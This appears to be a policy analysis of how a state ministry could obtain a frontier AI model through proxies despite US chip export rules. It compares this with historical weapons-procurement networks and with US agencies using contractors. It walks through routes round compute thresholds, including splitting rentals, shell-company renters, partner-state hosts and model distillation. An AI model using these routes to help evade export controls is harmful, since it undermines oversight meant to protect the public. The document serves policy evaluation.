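Using newer chips would not shorten the time needed to reach 10^26 operations. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 36,000 TPP, so the threshold falls to about 333 chips, which together do the same work per second as the 760 older ones. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers gets about twice as many operations from the same TPP, and could reach 10^26 in a little over five years.

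| Rented chips | Combined TPP | Time for M's run of 2×10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 12 million | 21 years |
| 333 B200s | 12 million | 21 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 158 million | 19 months |
| 49,000 H100s | 774 million | 4 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.58 billion | 2 months |

So the threshold is far below what anyone needs to train a frontier model in a useful time. The rental in M's two-month plan is more than 130 times as large. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the diffusion rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, treating it as a small order.

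One reason to set the threshold so low is that good models can cost much less than M's. DeepSeek reported a direct cost of under six million dollars for V3. At two dollars per chip-hour, that would pay for less than three million chip-hours, which 750 H100s could supply in under six months. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power, without a licence, to repeat a training run of that size. A higher threshold would have allowed several such runs a year.

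The threshold restricts using a model much less than training one. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so M's model needs 2 × 10^12 operations for each token. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, but even at a tenth of their peak speed, 760 H100s would produce about three billion tokens a day, or 300,000 for each of 10,000 analysts. If M got its model some other way, it could serve a large ministry from a data centre abroad without reaching the threshold.

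TPP also measures chips' speed but not how long they are used, so a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one afternoon exceeds the limit, while one that rents 750 for ten years does not. A limit in chip-hours would track training compute more closely, and cloud companies already bill by the hour. But an exporter has to decide before the chips leave whether it needs a licence. At that point it can find out how many chips a customer will get, but can only guess how long the customer will use them.

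### Splitting a rental

The rule counts the total a data centre supplies to all its customers from the listed countries, but it does not add up what one customer rents from unrelated suppliers. If ten such suppliers each rented 700 H100s to M, each would be below the threshold, although M would have 7,000 chips.

If M used the ten sites for a single training run, they might count as "linked data centres", because they would share work over a network. But each operator would see only its own customer, so only M would know that the sites were working together, and M does not need the licence. The technical obstacle may matter more than the legal one. Training across distant sites is slower and harder to manage, and M would need more than 130 such rentals to match its original plan.

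Operators may also split their services for lawful reasons. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries. An operator that disconnects its sites and keeps each under the limit complies with the rule. BIS may still accept the result, because ten disconnected clusters are much less useful for a frontier training run than a single large cluster.

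BIS describes the control as applying to overseas data centres, and a licence is required for exports, reexports and transfers abroad. The control therefore appears not to cover chips that have never left the United States. M could try to rent from a data centre in Texas, but an American court could order the operator to hand over its records, which M probably wants to avoid.

### Country or owner

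Country-based chip controls assume that a chip's location shows who benefits from it, but people can use chips remotely from other countries. These controls also let a company from a restricted country set up a subsidiary in a permitted one, while honest operators in restricted countries lose access to chips they would have used for local hospitals and banks. Restricting more countries shifts the problem, because developers can build the next data centre in a country that isn't on the list.

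The November rule answers much of this criticism, since its main test is based on who uses the chips and applies everywhere. If a ministry in a D:5 country sets up a company in Singapore to rent the chips, the rule covers the rental because the company's ultimate parent is in a listed country. The rule would still apply if the data centre moved from Malaysia to Portugal, for example.

F is a harder case, because the older ownership test missed the influence that M has through loans and purchases. The new rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a company from a listed country, and Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that this includes a customer from elsewhere that is training models for such a company or providing models to it. On that reading F's rental counts because of what F does for M, whoever owns F. (The rule refers to companies and entities, and a ministry is presumably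 an entity.)

The exporter must still know or have reason to know. BIS has put pressure on operators to answer questions, because those that refuse can no longer get chips. But the presumption does not address operators that pass on a false answer in good faith. F can truthfully say that two Singaporeans own it but falsely claim that it is training a model for Asian banks. To discover the lie, the data centre would have to ask F who its customers are and check the answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that existing contracts may give operators no right to this information.

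A control based on ownership therefore suits the problem much better than one based on countries, but it depends on facts that only the customer knows. This is probably why BIS has also kept a country list. A licence requirement for every large shipment to Malaysia lets officials ask questions before the chips leave, when they have the most leverage.

Compliance checks consist mostly of documents. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of a data centre's customer checks and tell recipients that a later change of use needs authorisation. Nobody has to examine what customers run. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power figures could expose a hidden 100-megawatt site, but not a rental of 760 H100s,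 which draws less than one megawatt.

### Partner states as hosts

A state can also ask another government to host the computing. The United Arab Emirates is the most prominent host outside the large AI powers. The chairman of its leading AI company, G42, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. The department gave Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, the same allowance.

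Either allowance would be enough to train M's model in two to three months. If M were an Emirati ministry and the licence terms allowed this use, it could openly order a frontier model from G42, with American chips and American approval, and would have no reason to use a shell company.

American conditions do constrain such a project. Holland & Knight reports that, under the November rule, advanced chips going to the UAE need a licence unless every party to the transaction is on a preapproved list. The list suits a partnership between governments, because Washington can vet a few large companies in advance and remove one that breaks its promises. It works less well if an approved company also acts for the host state. G42 would be the main source of information about its own customers, and the government best placed to check on G42 is the UAE's, whose adviser chairs the company.

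Suppose M is in a D:5 country and the host government quietly lends it time on an approved cluster. The operator would need a licence above 12,000,000 TPP, and using the chips without one would be a violation. American officials could not enter the building without the host's consent, but they could refuse the next shipment. A host that wants each new generation of chips therefore has a strong reason to keep its word, though that reason would weaken if it had all the chips it needed or could buy comparable ones from China.

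BIS also plans to monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the export control system. Maurer calls this kind of tolerance "sanctioning", the loosest form of state control over a proxy. The US would not have to prove that the host government ordered the evasion, so the policy is easier to apply than a charge of state direction. That also makes it easier to misuse against a country that fails to stop evasion only because its customs service is short of staff.

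### Buying access to a finished model

If M decides it doesn't need its own model, it can pay for access to someone else's, under its own name or through F, while the chips stay with the developer. The US restricts this kind of access less than it restricts chips. The diffusion rule's control on model parameters ended in November 2026, and no general licence requirement has replaced it.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly required Anthropic to have a licence to share two models with foreign nationals. This was the only serious attempt to control access to finished models. The requirement depended on each user's nationality, which Anthropic could not check. A test based on corporate ownership would have been far easier to apply to business customers, who have registered addresses and shareholders, but it would not have helped with individual accounts. It might well have let through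 F's two Singaporean owners, who would have failed the nationality test.

In this episode, Commerce treated use of a model as something it could require a license for, even though no chip or file left Anthropic's computers. The department soon withdrew the demand, so its legal theory remains untested.

The November rule may indirectly cover some model access. If F rents a large cluster in Malaysia and sells a D:5 company answers from a model F runs there, F is "providing" a model to that company as BIS uses the term. It is less clear how to count the TPP, because F might use 5,000 chips to serve customers worldwide, of which the D:5 company's questions occupy 50 at a time.

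Control over access to models depends largely on the developers' own terms. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused service to companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it does not sell, including China. This covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent. American law is less consistent. If the parent is on the Entity List but the subsidiary is not, the subsidiary's position depends on whether the suspended Affiliates Rule is back in force, and even that rule covers goods, software and technology more clearly than a model's answers. A developer without terms like Anthropic's could therefore sell access to such a subsidiary and reasonably argue that the sale was legal. The sale alone would not be evidence of state involvement, because most companies want better models.

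### Distillation

A customer with access can also distil the model, which means using its answers to train another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a committee of the House of Representatives. DeepSeek had already said, in material published with its *Nature* article in September 2025, that it had not deliberately trained the base model of V3 on OpenAI's outputs,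 but that web pages in the training data contained some of them.

Anthropic's totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer might reach in a few weeks. This helps explain why a developer has to look for patterns across accounts. It also means the attribution rests on Anthropic's own analysis of data that outsiders cannot inspect.

If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a two-thousandth of the 33 trillion that M's model needs. Distillation on this scale cannot replace the main training run, but it can improve the later phases, in which worked examples teach a model to reason, write code or use tools, and a few billion good tokens make a large difference. For M it would supplement rented chips, and it might let a model trained below every compute threshold perform like one trained above them.

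Neither company's accusation proves that a government ordered the distillation. All three Chinese developers compete for customers and had commercial reasons to copy a stronger model. Even proof of an American official's 2025 claim that DeepSeek was helping China's military would not show who decided to open the accounts. Better evidence would be a ministry's payment for the accounts, or an order specifying which of Claude's abilities to copy.

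## Weapons programmes hidden behind suppliers and civilian institutes

We have no documented case of a state building a frontier model through a proxy, so the best evidence on how such arrangements hold up over time comes from weapons programmes. Pakistan bought much of a uranium enrichment plant through private suppliers, and the man who ran the buying later sold the same technology abroad. The Soviet Union did biological weapons research inside a pharmaceutical organisation, and South Africa did chemical and biological weapons work in laboratories that looked like private companies.

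These three cases are a biased sample because they include only programmes that were exposed. They show how delegating secret work can go wrong for a state, but not how often it succeeds.

### Khan as Pakistan's buyer

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco does this with centrifuges, machines that can also enrich uranium for bombs. Khan's employer asked him to translate secret centrifuge documents and left him alone with them for a total of 16 days, according to *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, probably with centrifuge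 designs and a list of about a hundred suppliers.

Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to make nuclear weapons, so it broke no treaty by wanting a bomb. Like M with chips, it needed goods that other governments did not want it to have. But the export rules of the 1970s had large gaps. Two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished centrifuge tubes to Pakistan. Their government had asked them not to, but it had no specific ban to invoke. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) points out that the nuclear black market often did not explicitly break the law but used loopholes in national regulations.

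Pakistan's buying soon became public but continued. Western newspapers were writing about Khan by 1978, and the United States cut off aid over the nuclear programme in 1977 and again in 1979. But it waived the sanctions from 1981 to 1989 because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but the case collapsed two years later because nobody had properly served him with the summons. He kept visiting the Netherlands, and intelligence officials told reporters that the CIA preferred to watch him.

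Foreign suppliers could sell Pakistan components but not the skill to run them. Breivik and Toft date full operation of the plant at Kahuta to 1984, after technical problems. Political pressure for quick results had led to shortcuts, and centrifuges broke down.

To get results, the state gave Khan extraordinary freedom. He apparently had unlimited money and could use cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect what his laboratory imported or exported. These privileges made him an effective buyer and gave him most of what he needed to become a seller.

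### From buying to selling

In the mid-1980s Western intelligence services reportedly could not understand why Khan was ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples from his network in the late 1980s, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023). North Korea is believed to have received about two dozen centrifuges from the network around 2000, though it denies buying any.

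Libya was the largest customer, and its case is the best documented because it later opened its programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the NPT. Libya had signed the treaty but kept secret nuclear material and facilities that it was obliged to report. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces Libya's dealings with Khan to January 1984, when a Libyan official turned down his offer as too demanding for the country's industry. Libya bought some design information from him a few years later and thought it had overpaid. It resumed dealings with him in 1995, received its first 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997, and in 2000 ordered 5,000 of a more advanced model, later raising the order to 10,000. The network subcontracted the work to suppliers in 13 countries.

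By this stage Khan was a broker, and the goods did not have to pass through Pakistan. Fitzpatrick describes the Libyan sales as almost entirely private business, in a network that had begun under state control. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that American officials estimated Libya had paid about $100 million. RUSI repeats a story from the memoirs of George Tenet, then head of the CIA, in which the Americans put this figure to the Libyans, who replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

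One of the workshops was in Malaysia, and the country's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an unusually detailed account of it. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan, placed a one-off order with Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a factory with about 30 permanent staff. SCOPE made 14 types of aluminium component and shipped them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. Staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant sent by Tahir took back his drawings whenever a component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the copies on the factory's computers.

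The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. Breivik and Toft report that American officials doubted this, and that the owner of SCOPE's parent company was the Malaysian prime minister's son, which is a reason to treat an official Malaysian finding with some caution. But there was independent support for it in the parts themselves. When police showed photographs of them to specialists at Malaysia's own nuclear agencies, the specialists found it hard to confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge. (The police valued the order at about 13 million ringgit, then worth some 3.4 million US dollars. Breivik and Toft give 13 million US dollars, probably because of a mix-up between the currencies.)

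On 4 October 2003 a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers on their way from Dubai to Libya. The Malaysian inventory lists about 25,000 SCOPE components in them. RUSI estimates that Libya's whole order needed around a million parts, so the cargo was a small share of it. The cargo was more useful as evidence, because American and British officials could show Libya what they knew without revealing all their sources. Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December.

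British intelligence had known since 2000 that Khan was at the centre of an international network. The British and Americans let him keep trading for more than three years to learn who his suppliers and customers were. The Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box* gives more of the credit for Khan's fall to his clients. Iran, under pressure to prove that it had not made weapons-grade uranium, admitted in October 2003 that it had foreign suppliers, and Libya then disclosed much more. Khan had apparently written to the Iranians urging them to say that their Pakistani contacts were dead. Without the customers' disclosures, intelligence services would have had trouble proving the case in public.

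The advanced centrifuges Libya bought lacked essential parts, and it barely unpacked much of the equipment. Iran has since developed at least ten centrifuge models, though experts still disagree about how much of that progress is due to Khan.

### What the Pakistani government knew

Khan appeared on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, apologised, and said that no official had ever authorised the sales. The president, General Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

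Khan later gave a different account. In 2008 he accused Musharraf and the army of involvement in the transfers to North Korea, and said that Pakistani security officials had supervised the loading of centrifuge equipment onto a North Korean plane, according to a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the Indian think tank C3S quotes. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* adds that in 2009 the Sunday Times published details of a letter he had allegedly written to his wife in 2003, which accused the government of direct involvement. None of these accounts is reliable by itself. Khan stood to gain a pardon from his first version, and had good reason to share the blame once he was under house arrest.

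Other evidence suggests that some senior figures knew at least something about Khan's dealings. General Mirza Aslam Beg, who commanded the army from 1988 to 1991, has admitted that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges to Iran, but says Khan assured him they were outdated. A former American ambassador says Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding to help Iran's nuclear programme in return for oil and conventional weapons. Benazir Bhutto, the prime minister for part of that period, said she had banned nuclear exports, but also that "no Pakistani thought Mr. Khan was acting alone". The Arms Control Association notes that Pakistan's export rules exempted agencies of the defence ministry, so a weapons laboratory under military leadership might not have needed a licence.

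The best-known argument for the government's innocence is Christopher Clary's master's thesis, written at an American military college. Dawn reports that Clary found no proof the Pakistani state knew of the transfers, and argued that the dangers to Pakistan were too great and the benefits too small. This is a good argument against a deliberate government policy, but a weaker one against tolerance by individual generals, who might have expected to gain personally and might not have thought through the dangers. Breivik and Toft find it implausible that nobody in power knew, given the tight military security around the laboratory.

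Fitzpatrick resolves much of the dispute by taking the deals separately. The Pakistani state authorised and paid for the purchases for its own bomb, while the sales to Libya were beyond its control. The Iranian and North Korean deals probably fall somewhere between the two, and nobody can place them more exactly from the public evidence. Similarly, if F trained a model for M under contract and then sold a copy to someone else, proof that M ordered the training would not prove that M approved the sale.

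Delegation got Pakistan the enriched uranium it wanted, but Pakistan lost control over who else got the technology. Clary, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, calls the affair "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever".

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it while expanding its own weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971.

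Part of the new work went to Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines, while the army kept its own institutes. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind the West, and leading scientists saw they could get money for genetic engineering by telling the leadership it had military uses. The arrangement gave the army expertise and a civilian cover, and the biologists modern laboratories.

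Staff numbers vary widely depending on who is counted. The highest common figure, 65,000, covers the whole Soviet programme, at dozens of sites. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in support jobs or ordinary pharmaceutical work. The Federation of American Scientists says that only 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. Of these figures, the last is the closest to a count of the people who could have told an outsider what the organisation was for.

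Western governments got a large clue in 1979, when anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the question stayed open for more than a decade. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and revealed a programme ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. The two governments initially kept this secret, and the public did not learn his name until a British newspaper printed it in 1994, as Zilinskas recounts in an earlier article. Kanatjan Alibekov, known in the West as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and had run one of its largest production plants, so he could describe how the programme was organised as well as its laboratory work.

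Pasechnik's account led British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and US President George H. W. Bush to press Mikhail Gorbachev to open the sites, according to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat institutes in 1991. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had broken the convention and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits that year.

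The visits settled little, partly because much of the equipment for making a vaccine can also make a weapon, and work on dangerous microbes is legal if its purpose is defensive. Visitors could see what an institute was able to do but relied on its staff to explain why it was doing it. The military institutes, where visitors could have learned how the civilian research fitted into weapons plans, stayed closed, and Zilinskas found them still closed in 2016. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have since withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and insist that the programme was purely defensive. The documents that could settle the matter remain classified.

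The defectors gave strong evidence about Biopreparat's laboratories, but even they could not fully explain the decisions behind the programme. Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to know about decisions at the top, and its scientists learned much of what they knew about the military side from conversations with army colleagues. Historians still depend on secondhand accounts and inference to explain what the Politburo decided and why.

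The Soviet state controlled Biopreparat much more tightly than Pakistan controlled Khan, and there is no sign that the organisation went into business for itself while the Soviet Union lasted. But two senior people could reveal most of the secret, and when the state collapsed it could no longer protect the rest. More than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left after 1991, many for laboratories in the West.

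### Project Coast

South Africa had joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and had been under a mandatory United Nations arms embargo since 1977. In 1981 the government told its defence force to develop chemical and biological weapons technology. The programme, Project Coast, began formally in 1983 under Wouter Basson, a cardiologist in the military medical service.

Coast worked through front companies that had real laboratories and scientists. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories did the biological work and Delta G Scientific did the chemical work, supported by two smaller companies, Protechnik and Infladel. A company could recruit from universities and buy equipment abroad as the apartheid army could not.

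After apartheid ended, South Africa set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission to investigate the abuses of the period. Its *Special Investigation into Project Coast* describes hearings in Cape Town in June and July 1998, which concentrated on the apparently offensive side of the programme. Much of the evidence came from papers that the authorities had seized when they arrested Basson in 1997, including a "sales list" by Roodeplaat's head researcher, André Immelman. In its *TRC Final Report*, the commission concluded from this list and another of the laboratory's military projects that there had been an intent to poison individuals and that Roodeplaat had helped develop the toxins.

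The commission established less about the money. The state had funded the companies secretly and then sold them as if they were ordinary businesses. *Project Coast*, a history published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, has a chapter on allegations of fraud in the sale of Delta G and Roodeplaat. When the Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported, the government's auditor was still examining whether a cancellation fee was fair and whether the defence force had received a fair amount for its shares and loans. A separate inquiry into economic offences was also unfinished. The commission left open whether company directors had taken part in fraud with state funds. In 2002 a court acquitted Basson of the criminal charges against him, which included fraud and murder.

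The Truth and Reconciliation Commission also could not determine whether anyone had made unauthorised copies of the programme's data. The official set was reportedly on optical disks in a safe in Pretoria.

Coast was exposed through a new government with no wish to protect its predecessor's secrets, an arrest, and pressure from the press and campaign groups. Outside inspectors played no role comparable to that of the defectors in the Soviet case. Burgess and Purkitt date the programme's rollback to 1988–1994 and describe efforts to conceal its details for another two years. Gould and Folb, who had worked on the commission's investigation, later wrote an overview of the programme, *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2000).

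| | Khan network | Biopreparat | Project Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule avoided | Suppliers' export controls; in Libya and Iran, the duty to report nuclear work | Biological Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention; UN arms embargo |
| Third party | Private suppliers and middlemen around the head of a state laboratory | State pharmaceutical organisation | Companies secretly funded by the defence force |
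| Scale | At least 30 companies and middlemen; 10,000 centrifuges ordered by Libya | Tens of thousands of staff, including 1,000 to 2,000 pathogen experts | Four known front companies; accounts still under audit in 1998 |
| Time hidden | About 3 years for the buying; about 15 for the selling | About 17 years from Western governments | About 15 years from the public |
| What exposed it | Intelligence sources, a seized cargo and customers' admissions | Senior defectors | A change of government, an arrest and public hearings |
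| What the state lost | Control over who received the technology | Its secret, and later many of its scientists | Track of its money, and perhaps of its data |

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The hardware for a frontier model is easier to trace than the hardware for a centrifuge plant. Khan could order aluminium parts from a small factory whose staff did not know what they were for, and if one supplier refused, he could usually find another. M has no such choice, because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips. A customs officer who opens the right box can also identify an H100 from its label, whereas Malaysia's nuclear specialists could not identify the centrifuge parts from photographs.

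An inspector who recognises a chip, though, learns less about its purpose than one who recognises a centrifuge. Ten thousand centrifuges in a country with no nuclear power stations have few innocent explanations, but ten thousand H100s could belong to a bank, a film studio or a cloud company. AI is closer to Biopreparat, where visitors could examine equipment without learning its purpose, and AI has much better civilian cover. M's 100,000 chips are only about half a per cent of the estimated world stock.

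Electricity use raises the same difficulty. A 100-megawatt site is hard to hide, but F can run it openly, renting some of the chips to real customers and using the rest for M. This would slow the training, though perhaps not enough to matter to a patient ministry.

M would also need less time than the nuclear programmes did. Kahuta took about eight years to reach full operation, and nearly twenty years passed between Libya's first meeting with Khan and the seizure in Taranto. A frontier data centre can be built in less than a year, and M's training run takes two months. The British and American services could risk watching Khan for more than three years because Libya still had no working plant at the end of it. If they watched F for that long, M would have its model and later ones too.

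Seizing the hardware also achieves less once training is over. Without its centrifuges, Libya could not enrich uranium. But if the authorities confiscated F's 100,000 chips the day after training finished, M could still run the model on a few dozen other chips, which have enough memory to hold all its parameters. An interception like that of the *BBC China* would therefore have to come before or during training.

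For AI, the most worrying part of the Khan network's history is how easily its files could be passed on. The IAEA was disturbed to find that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon design material, was in electronic form. But Khan's customers still had to build things from it, and Libya could not, even with designs, parts and paid advice. The recipient of a finished model has far less to do. Competent engineers with a few servers could quickly get a stolen copy running and test it before paying. An employee of F who wanted to do what Khan did would not need a factory in Malaysia or a shipping company in Dubai. The question about copied disks in Pretoria would arise for everyone at F who had ever had access to the files.

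Centrifuge designs from the 1970s were still worth buying thirty years later, but a frontier model may be only average after a year or two. A buyer who wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep buying newer models, and each sale would be another chance for someone to notice. That would help little if an older model could already do something dangerous.

The comparison is hardest to judge on the risk that staff will expose the programme. A frontier project needs perhaps a few hundred specialists, against tens of thousands at Biopreparat, so it has fewer potential defectors. But despite its size, Biopreparat had no known defection to the West for over fifteen years, because its staff could not easily leave the country. AI engineers change jobs often and can find work almost anywhere. However, Pasechnik and Alibek exposed work that a treaty banned, whereas an engineer at F may see nothing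 wrong with training a large model for a government, which would be legal in most countries.

Insiders may also know less than investigators hope. SCOPE's staff did not know who their customer was, and Biopreparat's managers did not know what the Politburo had decided. F's engineers would almost certainly know that they were training a frontier model, so one who talked could prove that the run took place. But if only two directors dealt with M, that engineer might believe the customer was a bank.

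## Governments that bought or delegated what they were barred from doing

Pakistan, the Soviet Union and South Africa hid their weapons work mainly from other countries. To avoid a domestic AI law, M has to get past its own country's legislators, judges and ministers. American officials have tried this several times, using data brokers, a small surveillance contractor and a private arms network to do what Congress, the courts or the White House had restricted. The agencies that bought data say the law allows it, and the FBI says the surveillance contractor misled it. The arms network depended on deceiving Congress from the start. The CIA and West German intelligence also relied on deception when they secretly owned a Swiss company, but they deceived its customers and the Swiss government.

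### Buying records without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Phone apps collect similar records, and data brokers sell them to anyone who pays, including intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, asked a panel of outside advisers to study these purchases. The panel's report, ODNI (2022), stayed secret until June 2023, when the office released part of it. The release followed pressure from Senator Ron Wyden and a records request from the campaign group EPIC, according to *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, by EPIC's Baumohl (2023).

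The agencies can make these purchases because their rules count anything the public can buy as "publicly available" information, which they may collect with few restrictions. Location data from a million phones therefore falls into the same category as a newspaper. CIA staff are also supposed to prefer the least intrusive method of collection, and the agency's rules rank collecting public information among the least intrusive. The panel concluded that the rules in effect encourage agencies to buy data, even though a bulk purchase can invade more people's privacy than a wiretap on one suspect.

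The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The panel took no position on whether that was right, but it listed four arguments that might support it:

- Some commercial data, such as maps, reveals nothing private about anyone.
- People usually lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, and *Carpenter* may be a narrow exception that does not cover these sales.
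- Intelligence work may be a "special need" to which the ordinary warrant rule does not apply.
- The seller shares an interest in the data, so it can consent to the sale without asking the people the data describes.

The argument about maps is correct but does not help with location records. The argument about intelligence work is stronger, because the Court said in *Carpenter* that it was not considering techniques used for foreign affairs or national security. The argument from consent fits the facts of a sale, since nobody forces a broker to sell. But under that argument, a phone company could also sell the government the very records at issue in *Carpenter*, if a separate statute did not restrict such disclosures. ODNI was more cautious and said in writing that the agencies would collect persistent location data under surveillance provisions that require probable cause, in case *Carpenter*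 applied to them.

The agencies also did not know how much they were buying. In early 2021 officials asked all 18 parts of the intelligence community for an account of their purchases and did not get complete or reliable answers. Purchases are hard to track partly because a contract for a service, such as analysis, may not show that the supplier will use bought data to provide it. M could likewise buy analysis from F, and its procurement records might never mention a model.

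The panel recommended that the agencies catalogue their purchases, set common standards for them and protect sensitive data better. In May 2024 the office issued a policy framework for all the agencies and acknowledged in a statement that plentiful data and better analytic tools together raise significant privacy concerns (ODNI, 2024). The agencies apply these rules to themselves. A month earlier the House of Representatives had passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get. The bill lapsed without a Senate vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

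### The FBI's contractor and a blacklisted supplier

In 2018 the US Justice Department told the Israeli government that a company called Cleopatra Holdings could buy Pegasus for the FBI. Pegasus is a phone-hacking tool made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Deccan Herald's *A front company and a fake identity*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, identifies Cleopatra Holdings as a cover name for Riva Networks, a small contractor in New Jersey. The FBI installed Pegasus at a Riva building in 2019, spent more than $5 million testing it and decided not to use it in investigations.

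In early 2021 the FBI gave Riva several Mexican phone numbers and asked it to help find fugitives. On 3 November the Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List because foreign governments had used its products against journalists, activists and officials. Five days later Riva's chief executive, Robin Gamble, signed a contract with NSO's American affiliate, using the Cleopatra name and the alias Bill Malone. The contract was for Landmark, a tool that locates phones through the mobile network without hacking the phones themselves. The contract listed the US government as the final user and allowed the tool to be used in Mexico.

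The New York Times revealed the contract in April 2023. White House officials said they had not known about it, and they told the FBI to find out which agency was using the tool. According to *FBI's purchase of mysterious spy tool for secret investigation sparks probe*, the FBI found that it was itself at least one of the users.

The bureau says Riva misled it. A longer version of the same New York Times article, reposted in FBI News Review's *Trump faces new charges for trying to delete security camera footage* (2023), gives the details. A senior FBI official said the bureau had told its contractors in 2021 not to use NSO products and believed Riva had its own tracking tool. According to the official, Riva started using Landmark that year and renewed the contract in November without telling the bureau. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, ended Riva's contract after learning of this in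 late April 2023.

This account may be true, but the FBI was investigating itself, and the official spoke anonymously. His claim that no Landmark data reached the bureau relies on what Riva told the FBI. Two people with direct knowledge of the contract said that someone had used it to track Mexican numbers until 2023, far longer than the FBI says. Use by another agency might explain the difference, but none has come forward. Riva did not answer the newspaper's questions. The FBI also had good reason to ask Riva which tool it was using, because the bureau had previously bought from NSO through Riva, under the same cover name. The public evidence fits careless supervision somewhat better than a secret decision to keep using NSO, but it does not rule out such a decision.

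It is also unclear whether the purchase broke the law. The Entity List restricts what companies may supply to NSO, so buying from NSO violated government policy more clearly than it violated the export rules. In March 2023, an executive order then barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a serious security risk or that foreign governments might misuse. A senior White House official said the order covered Landmark because NSO made it. The FBI said it had not used foreign commercial spyware in these operations and that the tool gave it no access to any phone.

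### American spyware policy since 2023

The order remained in force in 2026, but the government's attitude to the industry had softened. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026), an NPR report, describes a $2 million contract that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed in 2024 with Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded company that makes phone-hacking software. The Biden administration paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, after an American investment firm had bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice. ICE closed the contract in January 2026.

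On 1 April ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote to members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware by the agency's investigators and that ICE complied with the order. He did not name the product. The old Paragon service may have ended, or ICE may now get it from a third party that bundles several suppliers' tools, which would make the purchase harder to trace in procurement records. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no other contract with "Paragon Solutions, Inc.", but this does not rule out a contract with the merged company or a reseller. NPR found no contract between ICE and REDLattice.

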